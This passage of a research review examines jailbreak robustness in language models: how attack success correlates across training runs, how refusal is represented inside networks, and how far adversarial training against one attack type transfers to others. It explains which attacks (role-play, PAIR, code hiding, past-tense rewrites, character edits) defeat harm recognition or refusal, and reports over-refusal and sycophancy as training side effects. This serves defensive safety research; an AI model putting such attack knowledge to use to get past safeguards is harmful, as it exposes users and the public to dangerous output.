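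The 78% supports the claim that prompts which break one model tend to break others. It is probably too high for models in general, because these models had the same architecture and safety training. Another 1-billion-parameter model, which Ai2 released, had almost the same safety training but different pretraining, and its correlation with them averaged only 0.636.

A single trait can't account for the 17%. The models trained on the study's main data recipe all had average non-refusal rates between 46% and 52%, so they would score almost the same on such a trait. Yet profiles from different runs on that recipe correlated at only 0.81.

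A short list of skills doesn't fully explain the differences between runs either. If one run produced a model that was unusually weak against role-play, that weakness would appear in the template effects, and an unusual weakness on fraud would appear in the request effects. The remainder should contain neither, but it separates the runs more sharply than the full rates do. Some of the remainder may be an artefact, since rates can't go above 100% and the effects can't always add up exactly. Much of the rest probably comes from many specific combinations of template and request that the model from a particular run doesn't resist.

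The part that the fit removed could still contain separate skills. Rankings of templates correlated at only 0.741 between runs on the same data, and Chang and colleagues don't test whether templates of the same attack type become stronger or weaker together from one run to the next. They released their labels for every prompt, so other researchers could check this.

Weaknesses to specific combinations tend to average out over hundreds of prompts, so they are compatible with a strong general factor in success rates. They matter more to an attacker, who may need only one prompt that works. They also make a second model somewhat useful as a backup. Chang and colleagues estimated what would happen if two models answered a prompt only when neither refused. Pairing models from different runs reduced the share of reliably successful jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as pairing models from the same run,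 with no detectable difference in over-refusal.

### How often a model breaks

It is fairly clear that the data had more influence on how often models broke than on where they broke. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in models' average non-refusal rates on jailbreak prompts, against 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval for the data of 12% to 70%. When a second classifier labelled the answers, the data's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%, so it is much less clear that the data matters more than the run.

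The training run accounted for 72% of the variance in how often models answered harmless prompts, and the training data for only 12%. Models that a developer trained in the same way may therefore differ by chance in how cautious they are, and these differences can make resistance to different attacks rise and fall together.

Comparing training data using one model per recipe is unreliable. In 23.4% of comparisons between single models from two recipes, the models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' six-model averages. The differences between recipes were small, with average non-refusal rates between about 25% and 35% after correcting for the classifier's errors.

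Later stages of training also add chance variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same ordinary instructions with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

A model's earlier training can also have effects that appear only after further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and finished the pretraining of each on a different kind of text. One copy ended with ordinary web pages and another with safety material, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. After the same fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training, which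 didn't focus on safety, then cut the first copy's refusals by 32.2 percentage points and the second's by 24.0. The safety material reduced this drop only when it came last.

Lu and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that sharing the order of the training text had no detectable effect on profiles. Chang and colleagues compared different shuffles of the same mixture, whereas Lu and colleagues deliberately put one kind of text at the end. Lu's team also tested mostly plain harmful requests, so their result is about how often a model refuses, not which jailbreaks work on it.

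### Other safety training and larger models

The run matters more than the data only when the safety training stays the same. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of three pretrained models with different public safety examples. The profiles of models from the same run but with different safety examples correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety training. Most of the drop came from prompts in a collection whose training examples had been part of the original safety data. On the human-written templates, the correlation was still 0.821. A developer who changes the safety data therefore can't assume that the old weak points remain, even when the pretrained model is the same.

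The classifier is another limitation, because it counted 52.8% of answers to jailbreaks as non-refusals, while human labels implied a rate of about 27.8%. Models from the same run often give nearly identical answers, so repeated classifier errors could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Pairs from the same run still correlated more strongly than pairs from different runs. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294, which is wide) and 0.203 with the classifier.

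The gap between same-run and different-run pairs fell from 0.173 to 0.150 when Chang and colleagues counted only answers the classifier labelled harmful, instead of all non-refusals.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion on the main data recipe. These results are no basis for predicting the gap at hundreds of billions of parameters. A direct test would require pretraining a large model several times, and even at 7 billion parameters, each run in an earlier study of random seeds took about 15,000 GPU-hours. There doesn't appear to be a comparable jailbreak study of larger models.

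The evidence from larger models is indirect. In the study of 20 open models by Angell and colleagues, the link between similar internal representations and shared jailbreaks was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their pretrained model, sharing more with it than with unrelated models. Both results are consistent with the view that models with a common origin have similar weak points. But the models compared differ in more than their pretraining run, so the results can't show whether a second run of the same large model would produce different weak points.

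## Refusal inside the network: one mechanism or several

The mechanism claim is that one internal process produces all of a model's refusals. Attack success rates can't be used to test this, because they don't measure what happens inside the model. With open models, researchers can test it by reading the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer, and changing them to see whether the answer changes too.

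### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In the small model OLMo 2 1B, the list has 2,048 numbers.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space can correspond to a concept. Researchers usually find such a direction by averaging the activations for each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for harmless requests and (4, 6) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation (x, y) scores 0.6x + 0.8y along this direction, so the harmless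 average scores 2.2 and the harmful average scores 7.2. A new request with the activation (2, 5) scores 5.2, which is three fifths of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations made refusals of 100 harmful requests much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

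This is strong evidence that refusals of plain harmful requests depend heavily on one direction, but weaker evidence that a single process produces them. Subtracting one average from another always gives one direction, however many processes there are, and several processes could all rely on that direction. Removing it was also not always enough to get harmful answers. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. Something other than the removed direction was apparently still preventing harmful answers.

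### More than one direction

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how training Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks changed its activations. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal, and smaller directions at right angles to it for features such as role-play and hypothetical narrative. The smaller directions could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. Removing certain trigger words from a harmful request could weaken the smaller directions enough for the request to get past the refusal training. The model had therefore learned partly to react to the signs of a jailbreak, which may be why some models refuse harmless role-play.

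Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently, and also cones, which are whole ranges of directions that control it. Two directions at right angles may still not be independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. They used a stricter test of independence that accounts for this, and some directions passed it.

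Arditi and colleagues' result is compatible with these findings. If a model has one dominant direction and several weaker ones, removing the dominant one will stop most refusals of plain requests. But independent directions need not correspond to attack types, so we can't tell from the number of directions whether persuasion and encoding, for example, defeat the same process. Two other studies compared attack types directly and seem to disagree.

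### Jailbreak vectors

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested whether different jailbreaks change a model's activations in the same way. They used 352 harmful requests, 26 types of jailbreak and seven open models, four of which were easy to jailbreak. For each effective jailbreak, they compared the activation at the end of the prompt with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 requests to get a jailbreak vector.

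In the four weaker models, the vectors for different jailbreaks pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. The jailbreak vectors were much less similar to two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues then reran successful attacks, subtracting the vector of a different jailbreak while the model was answering. Success rates started at 100% because only successful attacks were included. They fell substantially in all four weaker models, and much further than with a random vector of the same length. The method worked even when one jailbreak was in ordinary language and the other used strings of optimised nonsense. Three Llama models with stronger safety training gave similar results, though only a few attacks had worked on them.

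Ball and colleagues suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. One candidate is that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model, since most of the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from a direction for harmfulness. But removing that component hardly reduced the vectors' similarity to one another, and jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal more were not clearly more effective.

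The study left out multi-turn attacks and ciphers such as Base64, so it can't show that they share the mechanism. Also, restoring a refusal doesn't show how the jailbreak prevented it. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activation towards that of a plain harmful request, which the models nearly always refuse. This shift might stop even an attack that works in a quite different way, just as adding the refusal direction stopped an answer about yoga.

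### Probes that fail on new attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, or 36 per request, presumably because they also included each request without an attack. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations which attempts would succeed. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

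When the test attempts used the same attack methods as the training attempts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. On the omitted attack, average accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

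A probe can also fail on new attacks because it has learned to tell attacks apart rather than to detect why they succeed. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A probe that only identifies which of the two was used will be right 90% of the time. If a third attack is worded like the first but seldom works, the same probe will do worse than chance on it. Having equal numbers of successes and failures overall doesn't prevent this. Poor accuracy on new attacks could therefore mean that attacks work in different ways, or that the probes had mostly learned to tell attacks apart.

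### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings are compatible if attacks take different routes to a shared last step. A jailbreak vector that acts on that step can restore refusal whatever the attack. But a probe trained on one attack would learn to recognise that attack's route, which would be little help in predicting whether an attack that takes a different route will succeed.

The choice of models may also matter. The exception among Kirch and colleagues' five models was Ministral 8B, whose probes were consistently more accurate on unseen attacks. They describe this model as not safety-tuned. Ball and colleagues did most of their analysis on models that were easy to jailbreak. A model with little safety training may have one simple defence that most attacks overcome in the same way, and further training may add defences that fail separately. Five models are far too few to establish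 this.

### Recognising harm and refusing

The best evidence for separate routes comes from research that distinguishes recognising a harmful request from refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the tokens that a chat model adds after the request to mark the end of the user's turn.

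When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it had refused, but at the end of the whole prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the model seems to represent whether a request is harmful at the end of the request, and whether it will refuse at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

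Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell the two apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to which it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, such as making a cake, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It appears instead to make the model produce words of refusal, even when those words mean that a dangerous request is safe.

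Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied across harm topics, while refusal directions were more consistent. This suggests that models have several ways of recognising harm that lead to one way of refusing.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced the two steps, recognising harm and refusing, to different parts of the network. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Weng and colleagues compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They measured recognition by how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests, and refusal by how far each module shifted the model towards words that begin a refusal.

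Recognition of harm was strongest in the early attention modules and was present before assistant training, which didn't systematically improve it. After this training, the MLPs contributed more to refusal in all 18 models, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Safety training therefore seems mainly to connect refusal to a recognition of harm that the model acquired in pretraining. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports a similar result for another model. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished model a little, and those from after pretraining steered it much more.

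### Which attacks act on which step

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, an attack can interfere with either. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack. A role-play attack left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that hid the request in program code suppressed both, so the prompt looked almost harmless. In PAIR, where a second language model keeps rewording the request, the harmfulness signal disappeared but the refusal signal remained, which is puzzling because the model still answered.

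The harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its answer, but too late to redirect the answer. The signal was strong for role-play and PAIR and weaker for the code attack.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play more closely. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and topic, and measured how strongly the activations distinguished the two. A value of 1 means that they did so as strongly as for plain requests. These are the ranges for three models in the later layers:

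| | At the request | Where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play succeeded in preventing refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | – | 0.26–0.30 |

The distinction mostly survived at the request but had nearly disappeared by the start of the answer. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a system message and the role-play prompts did not, which could have affected the result. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern. Two of the four role-play settings, military intelligence and a red-team exercise (a staged attack to test defences), resemble authority pretexts, so such pretexts may also leave recognition intact.

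Even a single attack type may work through more than one part of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention components with what it would have been without the fictional scenario, which reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the part of the prompt that gave the task and rules, the most effective replacement was in an MLP five layers earlier and reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points. These edits show that the components matter, but they don't trace a complete path from prompt to refusal. A broader edit, which shifted all the activations where the answer begins, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

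Together, the studies suggest this rough classification:

| Attack | Recognition of harm | Refusal signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Mostly intact | Weakened | Chua and colleagues; Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Persuasion | Mostly intact | Weakened | Zhao and colleagues |
| Request hidden in program code | Weakened | Weakened | Chua and colleagues |
| Request nested in another task | Weakened | Weakened | Weng and colleagues |
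| PAIR | Weakened | Intact | Chua and colleagues |
| PAIR | Partly intact | Weakened | Weng and colleagues |

The entry for persuasion is based partly on a test by Zhao and colleagues, who used Qwen2's own harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests. The signal identified 75% of the persuasive prompts that the model had failed to refuse, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8%.

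The two entries for PAIR contradict each other. PAIR generates different prompts for different models, and the two teams measured the signals in different ways. Either difference could explain the contradiction. The classification is therefore provisional, particularly as most of it is based on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

Still, the clearer cases fit the two failures that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. Role-play and persuasion stop the model from refusing even though it still recognises the harm, which fits competing objectives. Code prevents the model from properly recognising the harm, as mismatched generalization would predict. But if safety training doesn't teach models to recognise harm, a gap in recognition may come from pretraining, and adding more refusals to the training data might not close it.

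### Stock openings

The single direction may result partly from repetitive refusal training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, whose training data are public. Many refusals in safety datasets begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Each training example makes the model more likely to produce the first word of the correct answer. If that word is always the same, all the examples push the activations in much the same direction.

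Labunets measured this concentration by the stable rank. It is the total squared size of a set of changes, divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. If all the changes lie along one direction, the stable rank is 1. For the first words themselves, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

The stable rank of this signal is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common. The model transforms the signal as it passes back through the layers, so the activations may have a different stable rank. But in fine-tuning experiments with artificial data, the activations also had a higher stable rank when the openings were more varied, and removing a single direction suppressed refusal less.

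The study covers one very small model, and the changes Labunets calculated from the training examples only partly matched the refusal direction in the finished model. But if the result holds for larger models, the narrowness of the refusal direction reflects how models phrase refusals more than how they recognise harm. Models trained to help with the safe part of a request, as GPT-5 was, may have a broader refusal direction because their answers don't all start alike, but nobody appears to have tested that.

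### One direction is not one factor

A refusal direction exists inside one model, whereas a refusal factor describes differences between models. Ball and colleagues' data show how far apart the two can be. Their vectors carried over between jailbreaks in all four of the weaker models, which suggests a shared last step in each. These are the models' average attack success rates for three role-play templates and two attacks that used JSON:

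| Model | Role-play | JSON format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 93.8% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 59.4% |
| MPT 7B | 53.7% | 84.4% |

MPT is the strongest of the four models against role-play and the weakest against JSON. The two columns have a correlation of about −0.6. This could easily be chance with four models, but the data show no sign of a common factor.

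Even if models share a single refusal mechanism, their resistance to different attack types can be weakly correlated when they differ more in how well they recognise harm in each kind of prompt than in how strongly recognition leads to refusal. Suppose that resistance to an attack is the sum of these two quantities, and that how well a model recognises harm in one attack type is unrelated to how well it does so in another. By the same calculation as for a shared threshold of caution, resistance to two attack types correlates at 0.8 if the standard deviation across models of the link between recognition and refusal is twice that of recognition, but at only 0.2 if it is half.

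A strong factor also does not imply a single refusal direction. If safety training strengthens several independent directions at once, differences in effort between developers can produce a strong factor, as in the example of the three budgets.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that role-play jailbreaks carry over from one model to another much more often than ciphers do. The two-step picture might also explain this difference. In that picture, role-play interferes with the step from recognition to refusal, which may be similar in many models because they learned from similar refusals, whereas ciphers interfere with recognition, which depends on what each model has learned to read. To check this, researchers could measure the recognition and refusal signals for every attack type in several dozen unrelated open models and see which varies more.

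## Whether training against one attack type protects against others

A training experiment is needed to show whether a model that learns to resist one attack type also gets better at resisting others. Correlations between models or a shared refusal direction cannot show this.

The results of such experiments fit into a transfer table, with a row for each attack type that researchers train against and a column for each type they test. For a model trained against type i, the entry for type j is the proportional fall in the attack success rate:

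Tᵢⱼ = 1 − (ASR of type j after training ÷ ASR of type j before training)

If training against persuasion cuts the success rate of format attacks from 40% to 10%, the entry is 75%. An entry of zero means no protection, and a negative entry means the training made the model more vulnerable.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests, and persuasion, format and encoding attacks each succeed 40% of the time. These are three possible outcomes of training it against persuasion alone:

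| | Persuasion | Format attacks | Encoding | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is one skill | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Each type needs its own skill | 80% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Training only adds caution | 80% | 80% | 80% | 31% |

The top and bottom rows have the same transfer entries and differ only in over-refusal. The 31% comes from the signal detection model. If training doesn't help the language model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it can cut the attack success rate from 40% to 8% only by lowering the threshold for refusal, and at that threshold the language model refuses 31% of harmless requests.

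Some researchers do the reverse, training a model against every attack type but one and then testing it on the one left out. This is useful to a developer who already covers five types and is worried about a sixth. But if the model resists the sixth type, that is weaker evidence that refusal is a single skill, because the sixth may closely resemble one of the five. It may not even be a new type, which was also the problem with OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

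### Fifteen plain requests

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest table of how protection transfers between attack types. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a small component that turns the output of some attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) up or down while the model reads a prompt. They trained this component on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests.

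In one version the harmful requests were plain. In another they were jailbreaks written by people, and in a third they came with nonsense strings from GCG, an automated search that uses the model's own gradients. Obidov and colleagues tested each version on five open models with nine kinds of prompt, using 235 prompts of each kind. These are the transfer entries for four of the nine, calculated from average success rates before and after training:

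| Trained on | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 93% | 87% | 85% | 87% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98% | 97% | 92% | 96% |
| GCG | 90% | 85% | 94% | 83% |

The PAIR column covers four of the models and the others cover all five. No entry is below 83%, and over-refusal rose only slightly, from 8.6% of harmless requests that looked harmful to between 10.3% and 11.4%. Training on fifteen plain requests, none of them jailbreaks, was enough to stop most jailbreaks, which is very close to the one-skill pattern.

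A likely explanation is that the models already recognised the harm in most of these prompts and the component strengthened the link from recognition to refusal. But the component can only rescale what a model already computes. It can't give a model the ability to read a cipher, for example, so the experiment is better evidence of how much unused ability the models had than of how ordinary training generalises. The range of attacks is also narrow. Six of the nine use automatically optimised strings, and none is devoted to ciphers, translation or long conversations.

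In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning broke four of the five models. Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30 or 120 examples, a mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Llama 3.1 then rejected about 97% to 99% of attacks, but it also refused at least 93% of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would give. Three of the other models collapsed in a similar way. If transfer were measured only by attacks rejected, these four models would have ranked among the safest.

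### Rewrites that a model invented

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained the model itself and got more uneven results. They first trained a separate language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them. This attacker's training included no known jailbreaks and used a reward that was high only when Llama's answer was harmful and matched the original request. They then trained Llama to refuse the rewrites that had worked, and tested it with five published attack methods.

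They scored answers from 0 to 1 with the same kind of rubric that Nguyen and colleagues used. The figures below are averages over two sets of 100 requests, and the last column applies the transfer formula to these scores:

| Attack | Score before | Score after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by mutation and selection) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 62% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 52% |
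| TAP (searches a tree of rewordings) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 50% |
| PAIR (rewords after each refusal) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | −48% |

The translation figure is unreliable because the starting score was so low. The score rose on one set of requests and fell slightly on the other. PAIR is more worrying because it stayed highly effective. It adapts to each refusal, whereas the training rewrites were all single messages.

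Markasserithodi and colleagues then repeated the training with prompts from PAIR in place of the invented rewrites and changed nothing else. This model resisted PAIR much better, but its average score over the five attacks fell by only 29%, compared with 43% for the model trained on the rewrites. The gap was widest for AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. TAP works much like PAIR, refining its prompts in response to the model's replies, yet it still got past the model trained on PAIR.

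This comparison is good evidence that the choice of training attacks matters, though it covers only one small model. It is weaker evidence that protection transfers to new attack types. The attacker had come up with role-play, fiction and academic settings by itself, and published jailbreaks use the same disguises, so the test attacks were new to Llama only in how they were produced. Even so, a set of role-play templates written by people worked 27.8% of the time.

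Some of the protection came from caution about fiction. The trained model answered only 44% of 250 XSTest requests that look harmful but are harmless. It answered 76% of those asking for definitions, but only 8% of those set in games, stories and similar safe contexts. This caution did not show up in a test of 100 ordinary harmless requests, none of which the model refused.

### Where transfer stops

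Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found a sharp limit to transfer in a task other than refusal. They attacked Laya, a model that chooses one of several options, such as a label for a customer's message. An attacker who controls part of the message can plant a sentence that steers the choice. Khan and P compared their standard fine-tuned version with one whose training data had 761 extra examples, each containing one of five fixed commands:

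| Attack | Success, standard version | Success, extra training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of command used in training | 24.1% | 0.7% | 97% |
| Newly worded commands | 36.3% | 3.1% | 91% |
| Claims that a reviewer or other people had confirmed the answer | 37.5% | 3.9% | 90% |
| Commands with disguised spelling | 15.5% | 3.3% | 79% |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | 34.9% | 35.3% | −1% |

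Training against blunt commands protected the model almost as well against appeals to authority, which is some evidence that refusal is one skill. It gave no protection against attacks that change the characters in the text. These attacks contain no instruction and only make the text harder for the model to read, so they counted as successful whenever the model no longer gave the right answer.

In another experiment, Khan and P also included some character edits in the training data and compared the result with a control model trained on the same number of unaltered examples. The success rate of unseen sentence attacks fell from 33% to 3%, while that of character edits fell only from 25% to 20%. So training on examples of an attack type isn't always enough if the type has many forms.

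A change that leaves a request readable can also get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. With up to 20 tries per request, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are old models now, but the result showed how narrow the effect of refusal training could be. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests against R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG.

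The same study suggests that OpenAI had defended the newer GPT-4o against GCG strings but not against past-tense requests. GCG strings succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time against GPT-4o. With the same judge, the success rate of past-tense requests rose from 47% to 65%. However, the GCG strings were optimised against Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so their success rate may instead have fallen because they suited GPT-3.5 Turbo better.

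Andriushchenko and Flammarion could fix the weakness easily once they knew about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with varying numbers of ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
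| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained the same number of refusals. Once refusals made up more than 5% of the mixture, removing more ordinary conversations gave no further protection and made the model far more cautious.

Training against one problem can also make another much worse. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a manipulated prompt as they would to a clean one. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against different problems and tested each copy on all of them. Training against frustration, in which the model starts to sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers, worked but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when a user is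 pressing for something dangerous.

Training against jailbreaks didn't reduce their success rate on the main test (49% before, 51% after), but it did weaken prefill attacks, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Prefill attacks raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points before the training and by 34 after it. The training also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken opinion, by more than half. Training can therefore help with a related problem even when it fails on the one it was meant to solve, though these results come from a single model, and the copies of it were not all trained with the same method.

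### Classifiers and new versions of an old attack

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier to screen prompts. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how quickly such a classifier could learn. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, and trained the classifier on these and harmless prompts. The average success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. For example, one altered version used Morse code, while the corresponding training attacks used the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes.

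This is impressive transfer within attack types, but the experiment can't show transfer between them because the classifier had seen an example of each of the six strategies. Averaging the results over all six could also hide a weaker result for Morse code.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports four tests of *AdvGuard*, a detector for attempts to extract a product's hidden system prompt. Each test left one family of attacks out of training, and the detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in that family with no false alarms. However, all these attacks have the same goal, so the detector could learn to recognise that goal whatever the method. Jailbreaks can be about anything from fraud to weapons, which probably makes them harder to recognise in a new form.

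### The parallel with image recognition

Image recognition had a similar problem years earlier. A classifier trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel could still fail if somebody rotated the picture or changed a few pixels a lot. Training against several kinds of change at once gave broader protection, but often less against each kind than training against that kind alone, and it could lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

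Part of the reason is that different changes damage different cues. A classifier that combines many faint cues from across a picture can still work when a blot covers one corner, but small changes everywhere may cause it to fail. A classifier that relies on one strong cue may withstand those small changes but fail when a blot covers that cue. Peng and colleagues cite an assessment that a decade of work and thousands of papers on the problem brought only "limited progress".

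The comparison with image attacks is limited. Unlike an altered pixel, a persuasive request has to include what the attacker wants, so a model that understands it can in principle ignore the persuasion and judge the underlying request.

### What the training has to cover

Protection generally seems to transfer best between attacks that leave the request readable and press the model to comply. It extends to new wordings with almost no extra training, and in Laya's case it extended to appeals to authority in the same way. Training on other rewrites gave partial protection against persuasion, but little or no protection against character edits and translation. This fits evidence from inside networks that persuasion and role-play leave a model's recognition of harm mostly intact, while hiding a request in code weakens it. Training that strengthens the link from recognition to refusal can't help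 much when the model hasn't recognised the request as harmful.

Past-tense requests are an exception. When o1-preview answered them, the summary of its reasoning often mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model went ahead because the question was about history. It apparently detected the harm but misjudged whether it mattered. Such gaps are hard to predict from the attack type, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this one only by testing it.

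The evidence is mixed on whether developers need more varied training attacks or just more of them. The invented rewrites in *CHASE* were more varied than the prompts from PAIR and gave broader protection. In *AttentionSwitch*, variety didn't help. Training on fifteen human-written jailbreaks led to an average rejection rate of 98.3% over the nine kinds of prompt. Training on five examples of each of three types led to 96.6%, about the same as training on fifteen plain requests. DeepSeek 7B let through 27% of human-written jailbreaks after the mixed training, compared with 7% after training on plain requests alone. With so few examples, the choice of examples may matter more than the number of types.

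When Obidov and colleagues increased the mixed training set from 30 examples to 120, the share of attacks that got through fell from 3.4% to about 1%. Peng and colleagues also found that generating more imitations of each attack helped dramatically, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped only modestly. A developer can easily generate many imitations from a handful of real attacks, but adding variety is harder because someone or something has to discover a new kind of attack first.

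No published experiment appears to cover all six common attack types by training against each one alone and testing on the other five. Doing this for authority pretexts and format attacks would be especially useful, because their classification is least clear. Covering all six would take only seven copies of one model, one trained against each type and a control trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

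### The cost in over-refusal

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* shows what can happen without harmless examples to balance the attacks. Its researchers fine-tuned two small Llama models on adversarial prompts alone:

| | 8B, before | 8B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Refused: harmless, worded like jailbreaks | 20–22% | 74–84% | 14–22% | 90–94% |
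| Refused: harmless, plain | 4.5% | 32–36% | 5.1% | 44–55% |

Both models became harder to jailbreak but seemingly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the same style. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′, which can be roughly estimated here by counting every unsuccessful jailbreak as a refusal. It fell from about 2.0 to 1.1 in the larger model and from about 1.8 to 0.9 in the smaller one.

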